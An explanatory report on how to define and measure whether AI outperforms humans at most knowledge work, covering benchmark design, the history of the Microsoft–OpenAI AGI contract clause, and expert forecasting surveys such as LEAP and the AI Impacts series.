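# Whether AI will outperform humans at most knowledge work, and how progress toward that point can be measured

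## What "better than humans at most knowledge work" can mean

Knowledge work is paid work whose inputs and outputs are mainly information, so a person could in principle do it on a computer. Accountants, programmers, paralegals and editors do it for most of the day, while nurses and site engineers do it for part of the day. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce many of the same things, such as reports, spreadsheets, program code and legal drafts. Forecasters have estimated when, if ever, AI systems will do most knowledge work better than the people who now do it, and companies have tied contract terms to that point. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

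Two people who agree on exactly what AI can do may still disagree on whether it is better than humans at most knowledge work, because "better", "humans" and "most" can each be defined in different ways.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is one piece of work, such as reconciling a month of bank statements. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do, and an occupation is a class of similar jobs. The usual catalogue for the United States is O*NET, a Department of Labor database of occupations with short statements of the tasks in each. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how researchers should build and report tests of AI at work, counts 18,796 task statements in version 30.2. Hua and colleagues define knowledge work as labor in which knowledge is both the source material and the output. They kept the O*NET occupations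 that need medium to extensive preparation, dropped a few statements outside their scope, and sorted the remaining 12,464 into 18 activities that recur across occupations. Analysis has the most statements (1,732) and rule enforcement the fewest (30).

Such counts are a poor denominator for "most" because one task statement may describe an hour's work a year and another the bulk of the week. Hua and colleagues warn that their counts have no labor-market weighting. The wording of a task also doesn't determine what good performance is. Compiling a table of figures from a set of reports can be the last step of an analysis or a check within an audit, and the two call for different standards.

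### The choices inside the threshold

"Humans" could mean the average worker in an occupation, the median professional, the top expert, or a professional who already uses AI. It could also mean one person or many. For knowledge work, the comparison is with a different specialist in each line of business, which is a much harder standard than any single person. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego reports an argument that AGI has already arrived, since no individual can master every cognitive task and a machine should not have to either. That is a fair point about general intelligence, but it does not apply to work, because a tax accountant competes with AI at tax, whether or not she can read an X-ray. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) grades systems separately on depth (how well they perform) and breadth (the range of tasks they can perform).

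"Most" is harder to define, because the share of tasks AI does better can differ from the share of jobs it can take over. Suppose an economy has ten jobs, each made up of ten tasks that take equal time and earn equal pay, and AI does nine of the tasks in every job better than the person who holds it. AI then leads on 90% of tasks, hours and wages, but it can't take over any of the jobs, because each still contains a task that needs a person. If those ten remaining tasks all belonged to one job instead, AI would still lead on 90% of tasks, but it could take over nine of the ten jobs.

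So we can infer almost nothing about jobs from the share of tasks on which AI leads unless we know how its failures are spread across jobs. If they were random, and AI led on each task with probability 0.9, it would lead on every task in a ten-task job with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%, and in a twenty-task job with probability of about 12%. To lead on every task in half of the ten-task jobs, AI would have to lead on about 93% of tasks. Real failures are unlikely to be random. If AI is bad at, say, handling an angry client, it will fall short in a great many jobs at once, as in the first version of the example.

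The answer also depends on how tasks and occupations are weighted. If the one task on which AI doesn't lead fills half of everybody's week, AI leads on 90% of tasks but only 50% of hours, which is not "most". Weighting by wages changes the answer again, because an hour of a senior lawyer's time costs more than an hour of a clerk's. A plain count of occupations gives a tiny one the same weight as one that employs millions.

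People can still lose their jobs before AI can do every task in them. If AI took over nine tenths of the work in each of ten jobs, one person might in principle do what remained of all ten, and the other nine people might be let go. Often, though, the remaining tasks are hard to separate from the rest of the job. Such a task is a bottleneck, which limits the gain from automating everything else. Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a book excerpt, compares today's frontier models (the most capable general models at a given date) to consultants whom a firm can hire only once. Each reads what earlier consultants left, does a finite amount of work, and is replaced by a new one. A true replacement for a worker would stay on the team and do the job from end to end, and the excerpt argues that the gap between automating 99.9% of a process and automating all of it can be vast.

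"Better" might refer only to the quality of the finished work, or it might also include cost, speed and reliability. The research group AI Impacts (2014) distinguishes AI that can reproduce a human's performance at any cost from AI that is as cheap as the human and usable in the same situations. A system that needed $10,000 of computing to write a $500 report could meet only the weaker condition. Reliability is harder to assess because a good average can hide serious errors. If an AI's reports beat a professional's nine times in ten but contain an invented source the tenth time, its average may be higher, but the company using it has to pay someone to read every report, so the AI is not working unaided. The date when AI counts as "better" probably depends most on whether the definition requires unaided work, since an AI that needs a supervisor is a tool within a person's job.

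Whether AI is able to do a task is a separate question from whether people use it for that task. AI Impacts advises thinking of feasibility rather than adoption, and ignoring any part of a task for which being human is itself the advantage, such as acceptance as a juror. Regulation or habit can delay use for years after a system is able to do the work, and a firm can also deploy a system before it is ready. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (August 2026), the research institute Epoch AI reported from its own polling that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. This is good evidence about use but weak evidence about ability, because workers whose AI could do the whole task would give the same answer if they had never tried giving it the whole task.

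### Why the standard moves

Employers rearrange jobs around whatever machines can do, which undermines many otherwise sensible measures of AI progress. Steve Newman, a writer with a long career in software, describes this problem in *Toward Better AI Milestones* (Second Thoughts, about 2023). He considered scoring AI by the share of open "issues" (public requests for fixes or improvements) that it could resolve on open-source software projects. This measure is clearly defined, can show gradual progress and is directly tied to useful work. But once AI can resolve an issue, somebody will use it to do so, and the issue leaves the list. Only the issues AI can't resolve stay open, so the score stays near zero however good AI becomes. Freelance marketplace listings and job descriptions have the same problem, because they shift toward work AI can't yet do. Newman calls such milestones "self-polluting".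 The best fix he found, suggested by David Glazer, was to measure the share of *closed* issues that AI had closed without help. That works, but the results are late and noisy, and they combine everybody's tools, so they can't be used to assess a particular new model.

The share of a job that AI does better than a human can depend on which year's task list is used. For example, a job might consist of ten tasks in 2022. By 2026 AI does five of them better than the worker, so the employer hands those five to software and gives the worker five new ones. AI then leads on half of the tasks on the 2022 list but may lead on none of those on the 2026 list.

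The human baseline also changes. Hernández-Orallo observes in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, published in an OECD volume, that human and AI capabilities co-evolve. A lawyer with an AI assistant may draft faster than the same lawyer did in 2022. If the standard is the current professional, AI must outperform the AI-assisted lawyer, and the threshold could keep rising for as long as a human adds anything to the machine's work.

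A usable definition therefore fixes a reference year, both for the list of tasks and for the tools that humans may use. The list then becomes outdated as work changes. An AI might outperform people on every task from 2022 while people still worked full weeks on tasks that nobody had listed. The AI would then have crossed the threshold, which concerns ability and not employment. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, also writing for the OECD, raises a deeper difficulty, which is that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did within it. A firm might stop producing a monthly report because its managers can query the data directly, and comparing AI-written reports with human-written ones would not capture that change.

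### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, made the first clear proposal to track AI against jobs in *AI Magazine* in 2005. He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. Researchers could measure progress toward passing by "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the passage at length.

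Nilsson took his examples from America's Job Bank, a public list that had more than 1,500 jobs according to his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). Six of the 22 jobs in his sample are fairly plainly knowledge work: financial examiner, computer programmer, paralegal, meeting planner, proofreader and geographer. A few more, such as family counselor, may count, depending on whether the work can be done by video call. The sample also includes dishwasher and roofer's helper, so his test is much broader than the threshold for knowledge work. He expected colleagues to complain that it was far too difficult, and he responded by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

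*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that Nilsson later modified his test to measure the ability to automate jobs rather than actual automation. He did so partly because the standard would shift as jobs changed. Many present jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip manufacturing did. MIRI favored his test over three others and outlined a way to run it, using a fixed list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, modeled on the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's license.

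Nilsson's test is easier to meet than the threshold in one respect, because AI only has to do a job "acceptably", not better than humans. It is harder to meet in another, because it counts only whole jobs. In the economy of ten jobs, his fraction would have stayed at zero while AI went from leading on no tasks to leading on nine tenths of them, and might then have jumped to one with the next model. The test defines the end point well but gives little warning of the approach. Tracking the approach requires a measure that also counts parts of jobs.

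### What a tracking measure needs

It has become much clearer since 2013 that an AI can pass a vocational exam and still lack abilities the job requires. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, passed the bar exam, but according to Second Thoughts it lacked the memory, reliable extended reasoning and firm grasp of facts needed to practice law. Exams work for people because human abilities come together, so an examiner can assume that a candidate who passes will also remember her client's name next week. Davis argues more generally that human tests are designed for test takers who have the basic features of human intelligence, which an AI may not have.

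Earlier milestones failed in the same way. According to MIRI, Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor, and the statistician I. J. Good still thought in 1976 that grandmaster-level chess would bring machines very close to ultra-intelligence. Machines beat the best players in the 1990s, but this did not change office work.

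Newman proposes four criteria as a remedy. A milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate, indicate real impact on the economy and society, address the question of interest directly rather than through a proxy, and not admit degenerate solutions. His example of a degenerate solution is a book "written" by the program Racter in 1984, which was published only because a computer had produced it. He judged that only two of his milestones met all four criteria: acing the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. Neither is a knowledge job, and the Putnam looks very much like the kind of proxy he warns against. Tasks that are easy to score tend to be unlike ordinary work. Three years later, Epoch AI still finds that most benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method) cover narrow assignments like fixing bugs and solving math problems.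 It expects repeated case studies to help measure performance on messier work.

An AI's score on a test of office tasks does not show how close it is to the threshold unless we also know how people score. An AI that scores 60% has nearly caught up with professionals on those tasks if they score 62% under the same conditions, but not if they score 95%. A measure of progress therefore needs a human baseline from people who do the work for a living, graded by the same judges under the same rules. It also needs a representative sample of work, because the tasks that are easy to turn into test items may be the ones AI already does well. It needs room above current scores, since a test near its ceiling no longer distinguishes better models, a problem called saturation. Finally, someone has to repeat the measurement on successive models to see how fast AI is improving and estimate when it could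 reach the threshold. Newman noted that once the tasks are public, solutions can leak into the training data of later models and raise scores without any matching rise in ability.

Even with all this in place, a score covers only what the grader checks. Hua and colleagues propose that every benchmark of knowledge work report four things: the activity it represents, the setting of the test, the work product that the next person or system needs, and the part of that product the score evaluates. Their strongest evidence comes from APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software engineering tasks. In one task, the AI must write a script that uploads a given file of user records to a storage service. Six automatic tests check that the script runs and leaves a properly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded invented users, one uploaded only the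 first record, and one uploaded scrambled email addresses. All three passed the six tests but failed an added check that compared the uploaded records with the originals.

They then read the test code of all 25 public tasks of this type, which involve connecting cloud and business services. In 13 of them, a submission could pass even if it altered content that the source data should determine. Two coders working separately agreed on 21 of the 25 classifications, then settled the rest. The authors confirmed the flaw in two tasks by running code. The audit establishes that wrong work can pass, but not how often real models passed with wrong work, so it can't be used to lower any particular score.

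A benchmark can leave out part of a job without being faulty. Hua and colleagues call an omission an evaluation gap if the task or the benchmark's claim requires something that the grading leaves out, and a scope boundary if the missing part was never within the claim. One public task in GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, is to create a risk assessment tool for reviewers of federal grants. In a real agency, someone would also have to sign off on the tool's results and archive them, but the task includes neither step. A high score on it is therefore evidence of the quality of a document, and showing that an AI could run the grant review would require evidence from the workplace.

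## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract and its definition of AGI

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave legal force to a definition of AGI close to the threshold in this report. The definition came from OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, including physical work. The charter does not specify which humans the systems must outperform or how to count "most".

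A vague definition of AGI does little harm in a mission statement. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. Microsoft and OpenAI needed a firmer definition because their contract made valuable rights depend on whether AGI existed.

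### A decision for OpenAI's board

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in exchange for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial license to its technology. GeekWire, a technology news site, reconstructed the deal from more than 200 documents in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against both companies. The license covered only some of OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies", according to the company's announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

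The contract became public years later as an exhibit in Musk's case. According to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, it is 36 pages long and repeats the charter's definition almost word for word, but with "a highly autonomous system" in place of "systems". Read literally, the singular is stricter, because a hundred specialist programs that together outperformed people at most work could meet the charter's definition but not the contract's.

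OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had "attained AGI". VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's explanation that such a system would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft could keep using earlier models but would have no right to any system the board declared to be AGI. OpenAI had insisted on this exception, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

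A board can weigh any kind of evidence, including experience from real workplaces that benchmarks leave out. But when a few directors vote without published criteria, nobody else can check or repeat their decision. In 2024 OpenAI also drew up a five-level scale of progress, ending with AI that can do the work of an organization. The scale did not help define AGI because it did not mention it (Fortune, 2024).

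The court records also raise doubts about how much the board knew. According to deposition testimony that GeekWire cites, two directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it from screenshots on social media. Altman described the launch as a research preview of existing technology, so not knowing about it was far less serious than failing to recognize AGI would be. But if directors learned about a product this way, they were poorly placed to judge what unreleased models could do.

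Microsoft also had influence over the board. The directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. While he negotiated his return, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and two colleagues discussed candidates for a new board with him by text message and objected to some of them. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it helped screen the people who could end its rights. OpenAI also had a stake in the board's decision. Fortune (2025) describes the board's power to declare AGI as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early.

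### A profit of $100 billion

In December 2024 The Information reported that an unpublished 2023 agreement had added a financial test. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, that total was about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the charter's wording, so an AI would have had to meet both the charter's definition and the financial test.

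The amount came from OpenAI's structure and had nothing to do with AI. In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped profit" company, which could pay investors only up to a limit. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote at the time that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining". Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The test makes sense as protection for investors, because it would have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI to leave the partnership before its systems could earn enough to pay them in full.

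The $100 billion profit threshold can give a false positive as a measure of AI. Suppose 500 million people subscribed to an assistant that drafted emails and summarized documents, and OpenAI kept $5 a month from each of them after all its costs. It would earn $30 billion a year and reach $100 billion in three years and four months, without the assistant doing anybody's job. The threshold also has no deadline, so a profit of $5 billion a year would reach it in twenty years even if the models never improved. Only the capability condition could then rule out AGI, and that was the vague part the companies needed to define more precisely.

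A company could also build capable AI without reaching a profit target. If several companies had AI that could do an accountant's whole job, they would undercut one another until the price was close to the cost of computing, and most of the gain would go to their customers. A company may also spend whatever it earns on training the next model. According to GeekWire, OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, but The Decoder reported during that period that the company was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029. AI could have outperformed people at most work before 2029 while OpenAI was still far from $100 billion in profit. If a competitor had built that AI, OpenAI's profits might have fallen.

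The phrase "ability to generate" may weaken this objection, since it seems not to require that OpenAI had already earned the money. Someone would then have had to predict a new system's profits, which depend on prices, rivals and computing costs as well as on what the system can do. The companies would have been arguing about a business forecast instead of whether AI was better than people.

Accounts differ on what Microsoft still stood to lose. According to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. In a separate article, The Information reported that OpenAI's board could still cut off access, and GeekWire concluded the same from the court records. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that its access to OpenAI's IP, the revenue sharing and its exclusive rights to OpenAI's programming interface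 would continue through 2030. Microsoft probably did risk losing access, because it obtained explicit protection against this in October 2025.

### A panel to verify the declaration

On October 28, 2025, the companies signed a new agreement. *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products either way. Several other terms still depended on AGI until an amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced six months later in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. The table compares the agreement with the amendment. The API in the third row lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.

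| Right or payment | Agreement of October 2025 | Amendment of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Azure's exclusive right to OpenAI's API | Until AGI | Ended |
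| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* gives the revenue share as 20%. If that applied to all of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, it would come to about $4 billion. OpenAI therefore still had a good reason to declare AGI early, and outside experts were a sensible check on that.

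The panel could reject a declaration of AGI, but the announcement gave it no power to find that AGI existed if OpenAI had not declared it. The panel's silence therefore would not have shown whether AI was far short of the threshold or well past it. Because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration, its failure to make one would have been some evidence that it didn't expect to convince the experts, though it might have had other reasons to hold back.

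TechRadar's *Microsoft says 'once AGI is declared by OpenAI' it will be verified* argued that the deal helped turn AGI from a buzzword into a formal, technical milestone. But it conceded that nobody knew who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or how they would decide, which undermines most of that argument. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* adds that the companies had not disclosed which definition of AGI the panel would use, and that Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition or timeline.

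The panel's decision could easily have depended on which definition it used. Fortune's report on the agreement paraphrased OpenAI's threshold as AI that can do most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks as well as a human or better. This version excludes physical work, and AI can meet it by only matching human performance. A panel that used it could have confirmed AGI years before one that used the charter's wording. Some expert forecasts also depend on a panel's vote on whether AGI exists, and they have the same problem unless the panelists receive a definition.

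On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to make clear that their October terms still held, including Microsoft's exclusive license and the revenue share (OpenAI, 2026). The statement said that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. It again did not give the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the $100 billion was still part of it.

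### A date on the calendar

The companies amended the contract again on April 27, 2026. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before and subject to a total cap. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, as did Mary Jo Foley (2026), a journalist who has covered Microsoft for decades, in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. The announcement does not mention AGI, but the inference is strong because the exclusive rights that AGI would have ended are gone and the payments now have a different end point. Only the rights to research methods remain unclear.

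A date is unambiguous and easy to check, but it doesn't measure progress in AI. If AI outperformed people at most work in 2027, OpenAI would owe the same percentage the next day, and if AI stopped improving, the payments would still end by 2030. The dates also aren't forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Microsoft was already giving 2030 as the end of the contract in January 2025, and that October the companies agreed to a license through 2032 that expressly covered models made after AGI.

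### Commercial pressure and the vague threshold

Much of this history would have happened even if the definition had been clear. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. A funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. Microsoft could block the change because the 2019 agreement gave it an effective veto over major decisions. In the settlement, the companies agreed to the new AGI terms, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

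By 2026 the pressure to change the contract came from other cloud companies. Foley reports that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon's cloud division would be the only outside distributor of OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action. The April amendment let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider and ended Microsoft's revenue share payments to OpenAI. Analysts Foley quotes also cite regulators' worries about customers being locked in to Microsoft, and Microsoft's growing work with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. None of these reasons depends on how well AI could do people's jobs, so the removal of the clause is not evidence that the threshold was near or far off.

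The clause's vague threshold made it hard for either company to plan, because billions of dollars depended on an undefined event. OpenAI's April announcement listed "greater predictability" as a benefit of the new terms. In 2019 the companies could leave the meaning of AGI open because few people expected the question to come up. Once that became a real possibility, any clarification would have moved money between them, since the easier the definition was to meet, the more it favored OpenAI over Microsoft. In that situation, it is probably easier to agree on who will decide, or on a date, than on a definition.

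None of the public terms required anyone to compare AI with working professionals on a sample of their work. Such a test would have given the companies something to measure, but it would also have given OpenAI a financial reason to train its models for it and Microsoft a reason to dispute the scores. A contract also needs a single moment at which rights change hands, but AI may outperform people in one occupation years before another.

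OpenAI has since moved away from the term AGI. Its new principles, published in April 2026, put less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. A few months later, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set a different goal: a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that they intend to define what that means when they get there.

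## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

A survey about when AI will reach a certain point has to describe that point the same way to every respondent. The most detailed description so far comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Since June 2025 the institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and about 1,400 members of the American public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) is the institute's report on the first waves. The expert groups gave similar answers in the first three waves, although economists have a reputation for doubting AI progress and company staff for exaggerating it. When the institute compared the groups pair by pair on each question, 32 of 408 comparisons (about 8%) showed a statistically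 significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

### The LEAP definition, clause by clause

In the eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists forecast when AGI would exist. For these forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

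A 90th-percentile professional outperforms nine in ten of her colleagues. An AI could therefore do better work than most accountants for years before it met that standard in accounting.

The word "every" makes the definition even stricter. An AI that met the standard in 299 of 300 occupations would not count as AGI, so the date depends on the hardest occupation. The definition is also limited to mainly non-physical occupations, so it excludes the roofers and dishwashers in Nilsson's employment test, as well as the knowledge work that nurses and site engineers do.

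The 90% clause is more lenient because it allows AI to fall short on one task in ten. The AI in the imaginary economy of ten jobs could not take over any of them, but it would just meet this clause if it also beat the 90th-percentile worker on the tasks where it led. AGI in LEAP's sense could therefore exist while every office job still included something that only a person could do well. The definition also doesn't say whether to weight tasks by the hours they take.

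The definition fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so an AI in 2040 would not have to outperform a lawyer who uses the AI tools of 2040. It's less clear whether the list of tasks is also fixed, since "the tasks that they perform" could mean the tasks of 2025 or those of the year someone applies the test.

The cost clause allows AI to be more expensive than a person. If a professional charges $500 for a report, the AI may use up to $2,500 of computing to write one. Few employers would switch to AI to save money at the upper limit, so the definition is about ability rather than savings. The clause counts only the cost of running the model, not the wages of anyone who checks the output. The definition has no separate requirement for reliability or unaided work.

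Finally, the system must be on the market. A model that a company used only internally would not count, however capable it was, and a delay in its release would delay AGI by the same amount.

These clauses set a higher bar than doing most knowledge work better than the people who now do it. The generous cost limit lowers the bar, but probably by less than "90th percentile" and "every" raise it. LEAP's dates are therefore best read as late estimates for the broader threshold. The institute's descriptions of the bar are also not fully consistent. A footnote in its summary describes the event as AI outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sets a stricter human standard and does not mention occupations.

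### What the panel forecast

Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never does. The overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%, halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation puts this in 2057 or 2058. For superforecasters, the overall chance is about 40% by 2047. These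 are approximations, because the expert with the median answer on one question may not have the median answer on the other.

These figures are forecasts of when a panel will vote that AI has met the definition, which could be well before or well after AI actually meets it. Nobody has a test that compares AI with top professionals in every office occupation, so panelists would have to judge from benchmarks, news and their own experience. They might agree too early because they are impressed by a system that excels at the work they know best, or too late because no one had yet tried the system on insurance claims or museum catalogues. A panelist who expects AI to meet the definition in 2045, and expects her colleagues to take five more years to accept it, should answer 2050. LEAP at least gives its voters a written definition, which Microsoft and OpenAI had not published for their own panel.

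The same wave included a much narrower question about time horizons. The research group METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model can complete with a given probability. The median expert gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The median forecast for AGI was 20 years later than this among experts and 19 years later among superforecasters. Most panelists apparently think that success on self-contained software tasks is a long way from outperforming professionals in every occupation.

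Their forecasts for the software tasks already look slow. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The experts then allowed up to four years for the horizon to grow from 3.4 hours to eight, which is little more than one doubling. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, about twice the best figure from less than three weeks earlier.

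### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP had already had problems with predictions about its own panel. In the first wave, panelists read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and it matches a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. All three scenarios describe what AI can do reliably for no more than a 2025 professional's pay, not how widely people use it.

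Panelists then predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. Experts' answers for the rapid scenario averaged 23%, which the institute reported as the experts' estimate of the chance of rapid progress.

The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panelist is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could reasonably answer 23%, but only the second sees any chance of a majority for "rapid". According to titotal, many panelists probably misread the question anyway, because it was long and complex and did not remind them what they were estimating.

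The institute corrected its wording and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that the world is closest to the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that a future vote can be scored, whereas nobody could settle objectively whether progress had been "rapid". It also maintained that the error did not affect its main findings. That may be so, but readers can no longer treat the 23% as a forecast of how likely rapid progress is. The later question about AGI does not have this flaw, because panelists gave the probability of a definite event, a majority vote.

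A second objection was that even the slow scenario described very capable AI, which some critics considered close to AGI, and that panelists had no option for anything less. The institute's researchers replied that panelists were choosing the *best* match, so "slow" also covered every slower outcome. They added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true in 2025. Readers who disagree about whether a one-page scenario describes the present or something near AGI will probably also disagree about when an AI has outperformed top professionals on 90% of their tasks.

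### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The questions have hardly changed, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes them as nearly identical to those in the 2022 edition. This makes the series better than LEAP for tracking how opinion has changed. The series also unintentionally tests how the wording of a question affects the answers.

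Some participants estimate when the world will have "high-level machine intelligence", and others estimate when it will reach "full automation of labor". VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* defines both terms. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Labor is fully automated when unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

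*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition of the survey, which covered 2,778 researchers. The table gives the years by which they put the chance at 50% that machines could do every task, and every occupation, better and more cheaply than humans. The two dates are 69 years apart. They seem as if they should be close together, since an occupation consists of tasks and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

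| Survey | Researchers in the analysis | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Different people answered the two questions, so no one gave contradictory answers. But the gap has appeared in edition after edition of the survey, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the 2023 results. It therefore can't be an accident of who got which question. The researchers who ran the surveys have not found a clear explanation. They think differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions may account for part of the gap, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

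One plausible reason is that the two words bring different things to mind. "Task" suggests a self-contained piece of work, such as writing a program or reading a scan, and AI researchers see machines master such work every year. "Occupation" suggests everything a person does at work, including noticing problems, taking responsibility and handling whatever the instructions leave out. These are tasks too, but few people would list them. "All occupations" also prompts people to look for the occupation that will take longest to automate.

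Some participants may also have forecast when AI will be adopted rather than when it will be capable enough. The survey's definition of full automation of labor requires only that occupations be *automatable*, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If specialists can interpret the phrase this way, a busy researcher filling in a survey could easily do the same.

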